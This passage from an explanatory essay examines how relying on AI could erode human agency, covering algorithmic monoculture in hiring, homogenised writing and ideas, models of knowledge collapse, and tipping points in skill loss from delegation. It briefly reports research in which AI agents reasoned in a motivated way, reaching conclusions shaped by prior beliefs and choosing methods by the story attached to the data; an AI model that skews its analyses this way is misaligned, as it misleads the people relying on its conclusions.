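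If the analysts use many models whose leans differ at random, the split returns to about half, but five models are too few. The most even division of five equally popular models is three to two, which puts 57% of analysts on one side. There is a 3 in 8 chance that at least four of the five lean the same way, which puts about 72% of analysts or more on one side. Even with 100 models, the split would typically be three or four percentage points away from half.

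The example assumes that the analysts would divide evenly without AI, but the result doesn't depend much on this. In the trial, the agent's lean determined about 72 of every 100 decisions. Even if 70% of analysts would have chosen the second method unaided, 80% would use the first if the agent leaned toward it that strongly.

It is less certain that people follow ordinary models as often as they followed the trial's agent, which was instructed to argue for one side. But a much weaker influence would still shift the overall result. If the model's lean determined only 20 of every 100 decisions and the other 80 split evenly, 60% of analysts would use the favoured method, far more than chance could explain.

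The example also assumes that the model has the same bias for everyone and that analysts don't discuss their work with each other, although a colleague or journal referee might well ask why they all did the same thing.

### Whether models lean the same way

*AI "Errors"* (2026) tested this by having AI models repeat an analysis that 164 human research teams had done. The AI models used a narrower set of methods, so their results varied much less than the humans'. On complex tasks, their estimates also differed systematically from the human ones, mainly because the AI models chose different statistical models. The human teams weren't necessarily right, but their quirks varied and could partly cancel out, whereas the AI models mostly shared the same quirks.

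However, a lean can depend on trivial details. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, asked an AI agent to estimate the same kind of effect in two programming languages. In R, the agent reported effects for individuals on every run, and in Python it reported effects for the whole population. Neither choice was wrong, and Nesta thinks the most popular software libraries in each language explain the difference. Two offices that use the same model could therefore lean in opposite directions because they use different programming languages.

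Nesta also had the agent redo an earlier study. The original analysts had concluded that the data violated the method's core assumptions, but the agent didn't reach that conclusion in any of its runs. If everyone used that agent, working in different programming languages wouldn't help them notice the problem.

AI agents can also have leanings about the subject itself. Eddie Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave agents identical numbers with different stories attached, in medicine, election forensics and geopolitical forecasting. The agents were more likely to reach a positive conclusion when the story was about something they already considered likely. Some also searched harder or chose different methods depending on the story. If election officials in fifty districts ask about a suspicious count, the answers they get may all reflect the same prior belief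 about fraud.

People usually take agreement among fifty teams as strong evidence. According to 凤凰网, Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that a shared default could create a "false consensus" and even make reviews of AI safety less independent. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) suggests a partial remedy for research papers. Before submission, researchers would have AI agents analyse the data in many ways to see which choices change the conclusion. The researchers would then either explain why the alternatives don't suit their case or admit that the conclusion depends on a choice. This helps only if the agents try different methods, which they may not do without prompting.

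### Two firms that use the same ranking

Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can also make decisions worse. People often compare it to farming, where one disease can destroy a region's crop if every farmer plants the same variety. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster and even when the algorithm is more accurate than human judgment.

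In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for every customer. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

If both firms use the vendor's ranking, the one that hires second gets the second-ranked candidate. If both rank candidates themselves, the second firm gets its own first choice unless the other firm has already hired that person. Having an independent second ranking can help more than the vendor's extra accuracy.

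Suppose there are three candidates, who would be worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to either firm. The firms' own rankings put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the vendor's does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan also use, a firm's average hire is worth:

| | Rival ranks for itself | Rival uses the vendor |
|---|---|---|
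| Firm ranks for itself | $124,100 | $122,900 |
| Firm uses the vendor | $127,700 | $123,600 |

Each firm gets better hires by using the vendor's ranking, whatever its rival does. So both use it, and both get slightly worse hires than if neither had. A much more accurate ranking would leave both firms better off, but Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under fairly general conditions, there is always some level of accuracy above the human level at which both firms use the ranking and end up worse off.

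The loss in this example is only about half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that a similar hiring market could lose and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves the question open for other models of monoculture.

That is reassuring about the quality of the people hired, which is what both papers measure, but less so about agency. The quality of hires could be high across a labour market even if a single vendor chose nearly every new employee and applicants it underrated had nowhere else to apply.

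### Whether people's ideas become more alike

Most experiments on whether AI makes people more alike have looked at writing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several of them. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote essays with a model produced less varied arguments. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to each other. Anderson and colleagues found the same convergence when people brainstormed with AI, even though each person felt more productive. Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that AI made their style more uniform and less complex but left their core content unchanged.

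This last result matters because a uniform style does little harm to collective agency if people still say different things. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, separated the two in an experiment with native and non-native speakers of English. Participants invented metaphors in one of three ways: without AI, with ideas from AI, or by thinking of their own metaphor and having AI help to explain it. The researchers then measured how close each metaphor's meaning was to the average of the others on the same topic. A higher number means that the metaphors were more alike:

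| Writers | No AI | AI supplied ideas | AI helped to explain their own ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Ideas from AI made both groups' metaphors more alike. They also narrowed the gap between the groups so much that the researchers could no longer detect the extra variety from non-native speakers. When people used AI only after finding their own metaphor, most of the variety remained. Their explanations still became more alike, which fits Sourati and colleagues' finding about style.

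For the town deciding about its forest, when residents use AI may therefore matter more than whether they use it. If two thousand residents work out what they want to say and then ask for help with the wording, some will probably mention the disused rail yard, but perhaps none will if they start by asking the assistant what the arguments are.

But people have a reason to use AI's ideas, because independent judges gave higher creativity ratings to writers who did. Each writer therefore gained from a practice that made the whole collection less varied. An encouraging exception was non-native speakers who worked with the AI in their own language, whose ratings and variety both benefited. The evidence for this exception is weaker because the group was small and its members had chosen which language to use.

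Dong and Yakura also tried replacing the writers with AI characters based on their backgrounds. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced about 75% as much variety as people writing without AI. Asking for variety may not solve this either. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites evidence that collections of AI-written texts add new content more slowly than collections of human-written texts, even when researchers vary the prompts and settings.

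The experiments show that AI's influence on people's ideas can fail to cancel out across a population, but they don't show how much it affects their decisions. People have little at stake in a metaphor, and those who borrow one may still vote as they would have anyway. Becoming more alike is also an improvement when a question has a right answer and more people find it.

### Why everyone can gain while shared knowledge shrinks

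The effects of deferring to AI can also compound through what people learn from each other. If the hiring manager works out why a quiet candidate did well, she will make better decisions, and other managers may learn something about quiet candidates too. The benefit to other managers is a learning externality, because she doesn't consider it when deciding how hard to think.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, built a mathematical model of this externality. In the model, a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everyone, such as which interview questions predict good work. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, such as what this particular team lacks. The two are complements, meaning that each is worth more to someone who has more of the other. In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if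 the person gets both parts right:

chance of success = G(X) × G(Y)

Here X is how precisely the community knows the general part, Y is how precisely the person knows their own case, and G turns each level of precision into a chance of being close enough to the truth. In slightly simplified notation, the person's knowledge of their own case is:

Y = y₀ + a·e + A

This adds up what the person knows at the start (y₀), what they learn through effort (e is the effort and a is how much each unit of it teaches them), and the accuracy of the AI's advice (A). Effort costs e^α/α, where α is greater than 1, so each extra bit of thinking costs more than the last. People keep thinking until a little more effort would cost as much as it gains:

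a × G(X) × g(Y) = e^(α − 1)

The term g(Y) measures how much a little more precision improves the chance of getting the case right. If people share more general knowledge, G(X) rises and effort is more worthwhile. More accurate AI advice lowers g(Y) and so replaces effort, because someone who already has a good answer gains little by thinking further.

The same effort also adds to general knowledge, which meanwhile goes out of date as the world changes:

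1/X(next period) = 1/(X + b·N·e) + D

N is the number of people who share what they learn, b is how much each unit of effort adds to general knowledge (X), and D is how fast the world changes. In a large community, one person's effort has no noticeable effect on X, so nobody takes it into account. The basic model assumes that AI advises on individual cases but adds nothing to X.

With some invented values (α = 2, y₀ = 0.5, a = 1, bN = 10, D = 0.2, and A = 0, 2 or 6), the model gives:

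| | No AI | Accurate AI | Very accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting one's own case right | 62% | 89% | 99% |
| Chance of a good decision just after AI arrives | 55% | 79% | 88% |
| Long-run effort, compared with no AI | 100% | 19% | 1% |
| Long-run chance of getting the general part right | 89% | 76% | 45% |
| Long-run chance of a good decision | 55% | 68% | 44% |

Accurate AI leaves people better off even after their shared knowledge has shrunk. Very accurate AI helps them more at first, but eventually leaves them worse off than they were without it. One person can't avoid this by giving up the AI, because her effort alone can't restore what the whole community has stopped learning. In the long run with very accurate AI, a manager who gave it up and thought for herself would make a good decision only 26% of the time.

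In this example, shared knowledge shrinks but never disappears. It can collapse completely only if people respond very strongly to incentives. The elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), measures this response. It is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1%. The threshold for collapse is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward would reduce effort by about a third.

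The number 4 comes from the case where little shared knowledge is left. The effort needed to maintain the stock is then proportional to X², so a stock half the size takes a quarter of the effort. If the stock halved and the elasticity were 2, people would cut their effort to half, and the stock would recover. If the elasticity were 6, they would cut it to an eighth, and the stock would keep shrinking.

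If the elasticity is above 4, the outcome depends on how accurate the AI is. Up to a certain accuracy, a community can keep its shared knowledge if it starts with enough, but loses it all if it starts with too little. Above that accuracy, every community loses it. The AI still gives excellent advice about individual cases, but in the model this advice is useless to people who don't know enough to apply it.

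Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a regulator might want to make AI advice less accurate on purpose. They also find that better ways of pooling what people learn always help, which makes this a much easier policy to recommend.

### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies of two websites as evidence that AI is already reducing shared knowledge. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions in public, people became less active after they started asking chatbots instead. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that the number of questions there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. On Wikipedia, the other site, people read and wrote less on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

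The comparison with other platforms makes it likely that ChatGPT caused much of the Stack Overflow decline. But the number of questions doesn't measure knowledge, and many of the missing questions may have been ones already answered. Kallel and El Louadi also point out that programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't see it.

If people solve problems in private chats with AI, the knowledge still exists, but fewer people can use it. When a programmer fixes a rare bug this way, other programmers benefit only if an AI company trains on the conversation, and they would then need the company's model to get the knowledge. This would reduce their independence even if total knowledge had grown.

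### What the critics dispute

Nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that doctors, lawyers and engineers will stop learning because a machine answers well, since they have licences, reputations and legal liability to protect. The elasticity probably varies widely between fields, but the model uses only one value. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary by the centre that published the model, also says that professions with mandatory training should be safer.

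This is a strong objection to the claim that knowledge will collapse, but less so to the claim that it will shrink, because more accurate AI still reduces the shared stock when the elasticity is below 4, as in the table above. Hiring may also be more exposed than medicine because choosing between candidates doesn't require a licence.

Kallel and El Louadi want researchers to estimate the elasticity from the staggered introduction of AI assistants across firms. They define it as how effort responds to the AI's accuracy. An estimate would be useful, but we couldn't compare it directly with the critical value of 4, which is for how effort responds to the reward for effort.

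They also question the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Their main example is AlphaFold, whose protein structure predictions are available to every biologist. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite AI systems that found faster ways to multiply matrices and others that prove theorems. AI may also help people share more of what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of a developer who uses AI to turn a one-off fix into documentation others can reuse.

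Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model so that AI supplies some general knowledge by itself. Shared knowledge then never falls to zero, though it still shrinks as the AI's advice on individual cases improves. But they hold the AI's contribution fixed. If AI systems make more discoveries as they get better, shared knowledge could grow even if people contribute less.

The objection is most convincing in mathematics and computer science, where a computer can check a proof. It is weaker for knowledge about which job candidates do well, since someone has to hire them and wait to see how they perform. It hardly applies to what the residents of a town want, because they often work that out by arguing with each other. An AI could produce many arguments about the forest without finding out which one the residents would accept.

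Another objection is that everyone in the model is alike. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins argues that it leaves out people who pass on knowledge for its own sake. She borrows the idea from anthropologists who think humans evolved to live long partly because grandmothers helped feed and raise the young. For example, a chatbot that supplies the answer about today's patient doesn't remove senior doctors' reason for training juniors, because they don't teach to get a better answer about that patient.

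Robbins is right that even a few such people would prevent a complete collapse in the model. Like the AI that supplies some knowledge by itself, they would add to the shared stock however little everyone else learned. But today's senior doctors learned by doing junior work. If AI takes over that work, there may be nobody to replace them when they retire. Robbins's argument therefore supports protecting junior jobs more than it supports relying on experts to appear.

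Another weakness of the model may matter more for human agency. It assumes that advice about one's own case is useless without general knowledge, but people often follow advice they don't understand. A patient can take the right dose without knowing any pharmacology, and the manager can hire whomever the chatbot names without knowing anything about hiring. If the chatbot's advice is good, she will keep making good hires long after she and everyone she knows have stopped learning how to hire.

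In that case, the model predicts worse results than would occur, and people who think deference is mostly harmless would be right that life keeps improving. But the manager could no longer tell whether the chatbot's standard for a good hire matched hers, and neither could anyone she might ask.

### One global AI or many local ones

AI companies train their models partly on what people write, and people increasingly write what they have learned from AI. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies whether this loop helps a society learn the truth.

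Each person in the model starts with an independent but imperfect estimate of some fact. People then repeatedly average their own view with the views of those they listen to, until everyone agrees. The best consensus would be the simple average of all the original estimates, but people usually miss it because they listen mostly to their own group and some people's estimates end up counting for too much. The model then adds an AI that trains on a weighted average of everyone's current beliefs, and people mix its output into their own views.

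Some choices of training weights improve learning across a wide range of possible societies if the AI retrains slowly, but no workable range of weights does so reliably if it retrains too fast. A fast system trains on beliefs it has just influenced, so it repeatedly counts the same opinion as new evidence.

The model also compares one global AI with several local ones. Suppose the people who live by a town's river know about floods and its shopkeepers know about trade. An AI trained mainly on the river residents improves what everyone believes about floods, and another trained mainly on the shopkeepers does the same for trade. A single global AI in this model has to give each group the same weight on both subjects, so giving the river residents more weight makes it better on floods and worse on trade. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues prove that replacing the local systems with a global one always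 makes learning worse on at least one subject.

The proof doesn't show that a global system is worse overall, and real chatbots don't have to give each source the same weight on every topic. A large model can draw on hydrologists for questions about floods and on economists for questions about trade. The proof is more relevant to knowledge that few people have written down, such as which streets flood first, because a model trained on the whole internet may learn little of it. The proof also assumes a single global AI, while today several companies compete, and their systems could correct each other's errors if they had different data and different biases.

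*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models how writers and an AI influence each other's language over time. In the model, a shared assistant draws everyone towards one style, but personalised assistants can let each writer keep their own. Content is harder to personalise than style, though, and an assistant that wrote in each resident's own voice could still leave the same option out of every letter.

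## Whether there is a tipping point that is hard to reverse

If it stays easy to stop deferring to AI, people can correct most of the harm once they notice it. For example, a town that receives two thousand similar letters about its forest can hold a public meeting, and a firm whose managers all use one chatbot can tell them to stop for a month. But several researchers have built mathematical models in which stopping becomes harder.

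Their models start from a feedback loop, a process whose results strengthen or weaken it. The more the hiring manager leaves to her chatbot, the less she practises. Her own judgment then looks worse beside the chatbot's, so it makes sense to leave the next decision to the chatbot as well. The loop can also run the other way. If she practises more, she gets better, sees that her own picks turn out well and has less reason to ask the chatbot.

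A loop like this can produce two stable states, meaning situations that a small disturbance doesn't end. In one, the manager judges nearly all the candidates herself and does it well. In the other, the chatbot judges them and she has forgotten how. After a busy week or a day's outage, she returns to whichever state she was in. A disturbance large enough to push her across the boundary between the two states, called a tipping point, leaves her in the other state even after the disturbance has ended.

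A feedback loop doesn't guarantee a second stable state. If the loop is weak, there may be only one, which shifts gradually as AI improves. People would still lose skill, but they would regain it if the cause went away.

### One person and one AI

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who does many similar tasks and can hand any of them to an AI. Her skill, s, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect performance. The share of tasks she delegates is p, and the AI's skill is a. In slightly changed notation, the two equations are:

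change in s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps]

change in p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − s) represents learning from practice, which is larger when she does more of the work herself and has more left to learn. The term Δps represents forgetting, which is larger when she delegates more and has more skill to lose. Δ sets how strong forgetting is compared with learning. The factor s(1 − s) keeps skill between 0 and 1.

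The second equation describes how her habit of delegating changes. The terms (1 − s)² and (1 − a)² measure how far her work and the AI's fall short of perfect. She delegates more when her work falls further short than the AI's, and less when the reverse is true. The parameter κ sets how quickly she responds.

Suppose first that her employer fixes the share she delegates, so that only the first equation matters. Her skill then settles where learning and forgetting balance:

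s = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

With a decay strength (Δ) of 2, someone who delegates a fifth of her tasks ends up with a skill of 0.67, and someone who delegates half ends up with 0.33, whatever their starting skill. If the second person's employer cut her share to a fifth, her skill would recover to 0.67. Delegating a fixed share of tasks can therefore reduce people's skill substantially, but it has no tipping point.

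Suppose she now decides how much to delegate by comparing her results with the AI's. She and the AI both have a skill of 0.5, and she delegates 30% of her tasks. Learning is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and forgetting is 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30, so her skill rises. Once she is better than the AI, she delegates less, practises more and improves further, until she has full skill and delegates nothing.

If she starts by delegating 40%, learning is 0.30 and forgetting is 0.40. Her skill falls below the AI's, and she delegates more until she has no skill left and delegates everything. Learning and forgetting balance only if she delegates exactly a third. This balance point is a saddle, which means the system returns to it after a push in some directions and moves further away after a push in others.

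The boundary passes through the saddle and slopes upwards, so a more skilled person can delegate more and still recover, while beginners can delegate the least. This fits the concern that a manager who has used a chatbot since her first week may never learn to judge candidates.

### Why better AI widens the trap

With an AI skill of 0.8, the saddle moves to a skill of 0.8 and a delegated share of one ninth. Someone as good as the AI can now delegate only about 11% of her work before she starts to slide. The same formula gives the other figures in this table, in which a shortfall of 0 means perfect performance:

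| AI skill | Share at which an equally skilled person tips | Shortfall in performance once fully dependent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 2.6% | 0.0025 |

The manager who starts with a skill of 0.5 and delegates 30% is on course to reach full skill when the AI's skill is also 0.5. With the better AI, the same starting point puts her far over the boundary, and she ends up with no skill.

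Better AI pushes people towards the tipping point in two ways. It outperforms more people, so more of them have a reason to delegate. It also raises the level of skill they need to outperform it, and a higher level takes more practice to maintain. Huang and Vishnoi prove that for anyone who delegates at all, some level of AI skill short of perfection would push them past the tipping point.

This is less alarming because, as the last column of the table shows, dependent people lose less performance as AI gets better, even though more people become dependent. They lose performance only because the model assumes that a person who keeps practising eventually becomes perfect, while the AI stays at a fixed level below that. That assumption may be reasonable for writing a kind rejection letter. But at a task where AI is better than any human could become, the dependent person would get better results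 than the independent one. She would still have lost the ability to manage without the AI or to notice its mistakes.

The trap is also easier to leave than it looks. If she stops delegating completely, then under the first equation she returns to full skill from any starting point above zero. Getting from 1% to 50% takes her less than twice as long as getting from 10% to 50%. She stays dependent because the AI comes out ahead in every comparison along the way, so she never chooses to stop.

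A firm could make an AI less attractive by attaching a penalty to each use. On a scale where total failure counts as 1, a penalty of 0.21 would make an AI with a skill of 0.8 no more attractive than one with a skill of 0.5. The tipping share for a person with a skill of 0.5 would then be a third.

People can also learn from the AI's answers, as the customer-support agents seem to have done. In a version of the model that allows this, both outcomes still exist, but in the worse one dependent people keep some skill. If studying the answers teaches them as strongly as disuse makes them forget, their skill settles at half the AI's level.

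More seriously, people may not respond to results as closely as the second equation requires. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people followed a chatbot's wrong answers almost as often as its right ones. Someone who delegates out of habit, whatever the results, is closer to the case of fixed delegation, which has only one outcome. For many decisions there are no results to respond to, since the manager never sees how a rejected candidate would have done. The loop should be strongest in work with quick, clear feedback, but people also seem most able to learn from AI in that kind of work.

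### When people copy each other

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, add other people. Their equations, in the same notation, are:

change in s = α(s + ε)(1 − s)(1 − p) − βsp

change in p = p(1 − p) × [γ(a − s) + δp̄]

In the first equation, skill again grows through learning (at rate α) and declines through forgetting (at rate β). The small number ε lets someone with no skill start learning again. The new variable is p̄, the average share that people delegate, and δ is how strongly they imitate that average.

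In the paper's baseline, γ and δ are equal, so people delegate more whenever their skill is below the AI's skill plus the average share of work delegated. Suppose the AI's skill is 0.6 and the manager's colleagues delegate 30% of their work. Everyone with a skill below 0.9 then delegates more, including a manager at 0.85, who is better than the AI. Her colleagues' delegation has the same effect on her as raising the AI's skill from 0.6 to 0.9 would have if nobody delegated. In this way, one person's deference can weaken another person's skill even if the two never discuss a decision.

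Park and colleagues varied the AI's skill level in a simulation of 100 people that included some random variation. The people's average skill stayed above 0.8 when the AI's skill was below 0.8, but it ended at 0.59 when the AI's skill was 0.85, at 0.16 when the AI's skill was 0.90 and at 0.05 when it was 0.95. The researchers place the threshold at about 0.85, where average skill falls most steeply.

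They then tested mandatory practice with an AI skill of 0.9. Requiring people to do 20% of their tasks without AI raised their final skill from 0.159 to 0.305. This is still less than a third of full skill, though the paper describes it as 92% more capability and elsewhere as preserving most of it. People had to do 40% of their tasks unaided to keep just over half. Unreliable AI also helped, with final skill reaching 0.346 when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, compared with 0.127 when it never failed.

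### Where the 0.85 comes from

The threshold depends on how the simulation was set up, including how skilled people are at the start and how much they delegate. The simulated people who lost their skills at an AI level of roughly 0.85 began with an average skill of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of their work. When Park and colleagues instead started people at a skill of 0.95 and a delegated share of 2%, and left out the random variation, the simulated people stayed highly skilled at AI levels well above 0.85. In the equations themselves, the skilled state remains stable until the AI's skill reaches 1.

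It is also hard to say which real AI has a skill of 0.85. The paper divides a model's scores on four tests, including medical and bar exams, by the scores of human experts. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 two years later. If these figures are taken literally, AI passed the 0.85 threshold more than three years ago. That doesn't refute the paper's model, which may describe a slow process. But passing a bar exam is a small part of being a lawyer, and using one lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result reduces its overall score to 0.83, below the threshold.

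The main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores. It also scores better than alternative models with 16 or 30 parameters on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The model probably takes each country's first score as given, since nothing else in it could put Indonesia so far below Finland. If so, much of its fit comes from high-scoring countries tending to keep their high scores. The rival models needed a parameter for each country's starting level, which counted against them in the comparison.

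The fit also uses internet adoption as a proxy for delegation to AI, and chatbots barely existed before the last of these tests. Scores fell for other reasons too. The average dropped 28 points over the period, 17 of them between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish the cause.

Even a perfect fit would not show whether there is a tipping point. The researchers used internet adoption as an input instead of having the model predict it, so the equation for how people choose to delegate played no part. They tested only whether skill falls as technology use rises, which would also happen in a system with one stable state and therefore no tipping point.

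They also set forgetting rates from the Turkish, Polish, GPS and pilot studies, using one measurement for each. They say current evidence supports the decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis, or the two stable states.

### Who still has the skill

People's ability to go back to working without AI depends partly on whether anyone is left for them to copy. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, model people who imitate whoever earns more. People who work without AI earn according to their skill, up to 1 for a full expert. People who work with AI earn a fixed benefit minus a penalty that grows as more people use it, because AI-assisted work becomes less distinctive.

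In a simple version of the model, everyone has the population's average skill. As the benefit of AI rises, most people keep working without it until the benefit reaches 0.92, when nearly everyone switches to AI. If the benefit later falls, they return to working without AI only when it drops to 0.33, because they now have too little skill to earn more on their own while the benefit is higher. Physicists call this kind of delay hysteresis.

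In a more realistic version of the model, each person has their own skill level. People who still work without AI keep practising and stay skilled, so they remain an attractive example even when most others have lost their skill. With the paper's settings, adoption takes off at 0.96 and people return to working without AI at 0.79. The gap between these thresholds shrinks from 0.59 to 0.17, and it can disappear if people stick with their choices for long enough. But the population may then divide into experts and people who can do very little alone.

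A strong enough penalty for similar work limits adoption, so there is no tipping point. More varied AI output weakens this effect. In one example, it lowered the point of return from 0.79 to 0.65. Varied output could therefore help the town hear about the disused rail yard but also make it harder for people to stop relying on AI.

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, looks more closely at how AI adoption could be reversed. For example, suppose every manager in a city uses a chatbot to judge candidates, and one of them decides to judge candidates herself again. At first she does it badly, so nobody copies her, and she may give up before she improves. The city returns to human judgment only if people like her persuade others faster than they give up.

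In this model, whether a fully dependent population can return depends on how fast people relearn, not on how fast they forget. People go back when the benefit of AI falls below a threshold, and doubling the speed of relearning raises that threshold from 0.32 to 0.49. This suggests spending money on training for people who want to resume a task.

Forgetting has more effect on how easily people get stuck with AI. Lambiotte simulates a temporary increase in the benefit of AI, which doubles from 0.6 to 1.2 and then returns to 0.6. When the increase lasted 15 units of time, the population went back to working mostly without AI in every run, but when it lasted 17, the population stayed with AI in every run. If people reconsider their habits about once a week, these periods are about 15 and 17 weeks. When people forget faster, an even shorter increase is enough to keep them using AI.

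The same starting averages can also lead to either outcome. In one set of simulations, 70% of people used AI at the start and average skill was 0.6. Everyone eventually stopped using AI when a large share of the non-users were skilled, but everyone ended up using it when AI users held most of the skill, because the users' skill was already fading. A given amount of skill counted for about three times as much if a non-user had it.

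Neither of these models was fitted to data on real people using AI, but they are useful for showing how much the results depend on modelling choices that are easy to overlook. Modelling each person's skills separately removes most of the gap that a model based on averages predicts, so the simplest models probably exaggerate how hard it is to go back.

### A cliff in one person's skill

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, propose a different kind of threshold, the surrender threshold. They expect a person's unaided performance to hold up fairly well as she delegates more, then drop sharply once her total delegation passes a certain amount. Past that point, they also expect her to become slower to take over, less comfortable with uncertainty and more reluctant to switch the AI off.

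Margondai and colleagues' threshold is a point in one person's history of delegating. Park and colleagues' threshold is a level of AI skill, and Huang and Vishnoi's boundary depends on the combination of a person's current skill and habits. Evidence for one wouldn't establish the others. Margondai and colleagues cite the enrichment paradox paper as consistent with their idea, but it has no data on individuals crossing a threshold.

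They say their claim of a surrender threshold would be wrong if researchers followed people for a long time, tested them regularly without AI, and found that performance fell in a straight line across the whole range of delegation.

The researchers would have to look at each person separately. Suppose ten managers each lose their judgment suddenly, one a month from January to October. Their average would fall by the same amount every month, even though each manager's loss was sudden.

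However, a curved decline in skill would not by itself be evidence for the surrender threshold. In most of the models above, the skill of someone who delegates everything already falls along a curve that is steepest at the beginning. The useful comparison is between people who lose most of their skill early and people who keep it for a long time and then lose it quickly.

Even a clear, sudden drop in skill wouldn't show that the loss is hard to reverse, because the person could recover the skill in a fortnight. Margondai and colleagues accept that people relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it, as a century of memory research has found, but they are concerned about the delay. A pilot who needs three weeks to regain her navigation skills has a problem if the computer fails before then.

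In the most advanced proposed stage, called preference inversion, people no longer want the lost ability back. The term applies only to someone who prefers to delegate, can no longer do the task alone, and denies or discounts the loss. It doesn't apply to a captain who is happy to navigate by satellite but knows she can't use a sextant.

### Whether people recover

The claim that dependence is practically irreversible comes mainly from Park and colleagues, who write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. Their equation doesn't support this. The paper gives about 2,000 time steps in one place for skill to climb from zero to one half without AI, and recovery times between 28 and 78 in another. Solving the equation with the baseline values gives about 92. Full delegation takes about 23 steps to halve someone's skill and about 150 to reduce it to 1%. Recovery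 is slower than the early part of the loss, but not twenty times slower.

The paper also describes the Turkish students who used the guided tutor as having "recovered fully", but they had shown no loss to recover from. Nobody took AI away from a dependent group and tracked whether it recovered over time.

The little evidence from taking AI away is mildly reassuring. The Norwegian doctors did no significantly worse after researchers took their software away, though the trial was small. Institutions can also reverse course. The US Naval Academy brought back celestial navigation about nine years after dropping it. The Academy could still find people to teach the subject, which might not be true after forty years. Frigerio and colleagues point out that experiments haven't yet established whether short-term effects of AI turn into lasting losses of skill.

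But the Norwegian doctors had to give up the software. In most of these models, people could recover if they stopped using AI, but they stay dependent because stopping doesn't look worthwhile to them. A test of the tipping point therefore has to let people choose whether to stop.

A company could test for a tipping point by giving its hiring managers free access to a chatbot for one, four or twelve months, chosen at random, and then charging their departments the normal price. It would test the managers' unaided judgment before the free period, at the end of it and a year later. If there is a tipping point, managers with short access should mostly return to their old habits, while those with long access should keep using the chatbot at the same price and their unaided judgment should keep getting worse. If there is none, all three groups should drift back to similar habits, though some might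 take longer.

Managers might also keep using the chatbot because they like it. To check this, the company could offer half of each group a refresher course in judging candidates. If managers keep using the chatbot because they have lost skill, the course should lead more of them to decide for themselves again. If they prefer the chatbot, the course should make little difference.

Huang and Vishnoi describe two related findings that would count against their model. One is that people on opposite sides of the estimated boundary end up with similar skills. The other is that early reliance on AI makes no difference to later skill among people who started out equally able. So far they have tried their method only on synthetic data.

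### What the equations leave out

None of these models includes voters, owners or laws. They describe how well people do tasks and how many tasks they hand over, not who holds political power. A town could lose the ability to draft planning documents without AI and still vote out the council that approved them. Officials could also keep all their skills but lose their influence, if competition or a change in the law took decisions away from them.

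The models leave out politics, which makes dependence look harder to escape in one respect. People in the models can escape it only one at a time, by comparing results or copying someone who earns more, whereas real professions can act together. The American aviation regulator, for example, recommends that airline pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low. That policy doesn't require any single pilot to believe that practice will benefit her.

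In another respect, the models make reversal look too easy, because they assume the old way of working is still available. A manager who relearns how to judge candidates will still have ten times as many applications as before. If her firm has also disbanded its recruiting team and signed a long contract for screening software, regaining her skill won't be enough for her to take back the hiring decisions.

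## Measurements that could show the shift early

A firm may discover that none of its managers can judge a job candidate without a chatbot only after it has disbanded the team that could have taught them. A measurement is useful as a warning only if it changes before that team is gone.

How much people use AI is the easiest thing to count, but it is a poor warning sign of lost agency because relying on a machine can also let a person do more. A reply to *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a musical instrument. A composer relies on a piano to make sounds she could never sing. A better measure would show whether people's own judgment still changes the outcome.

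### Counting who can decide

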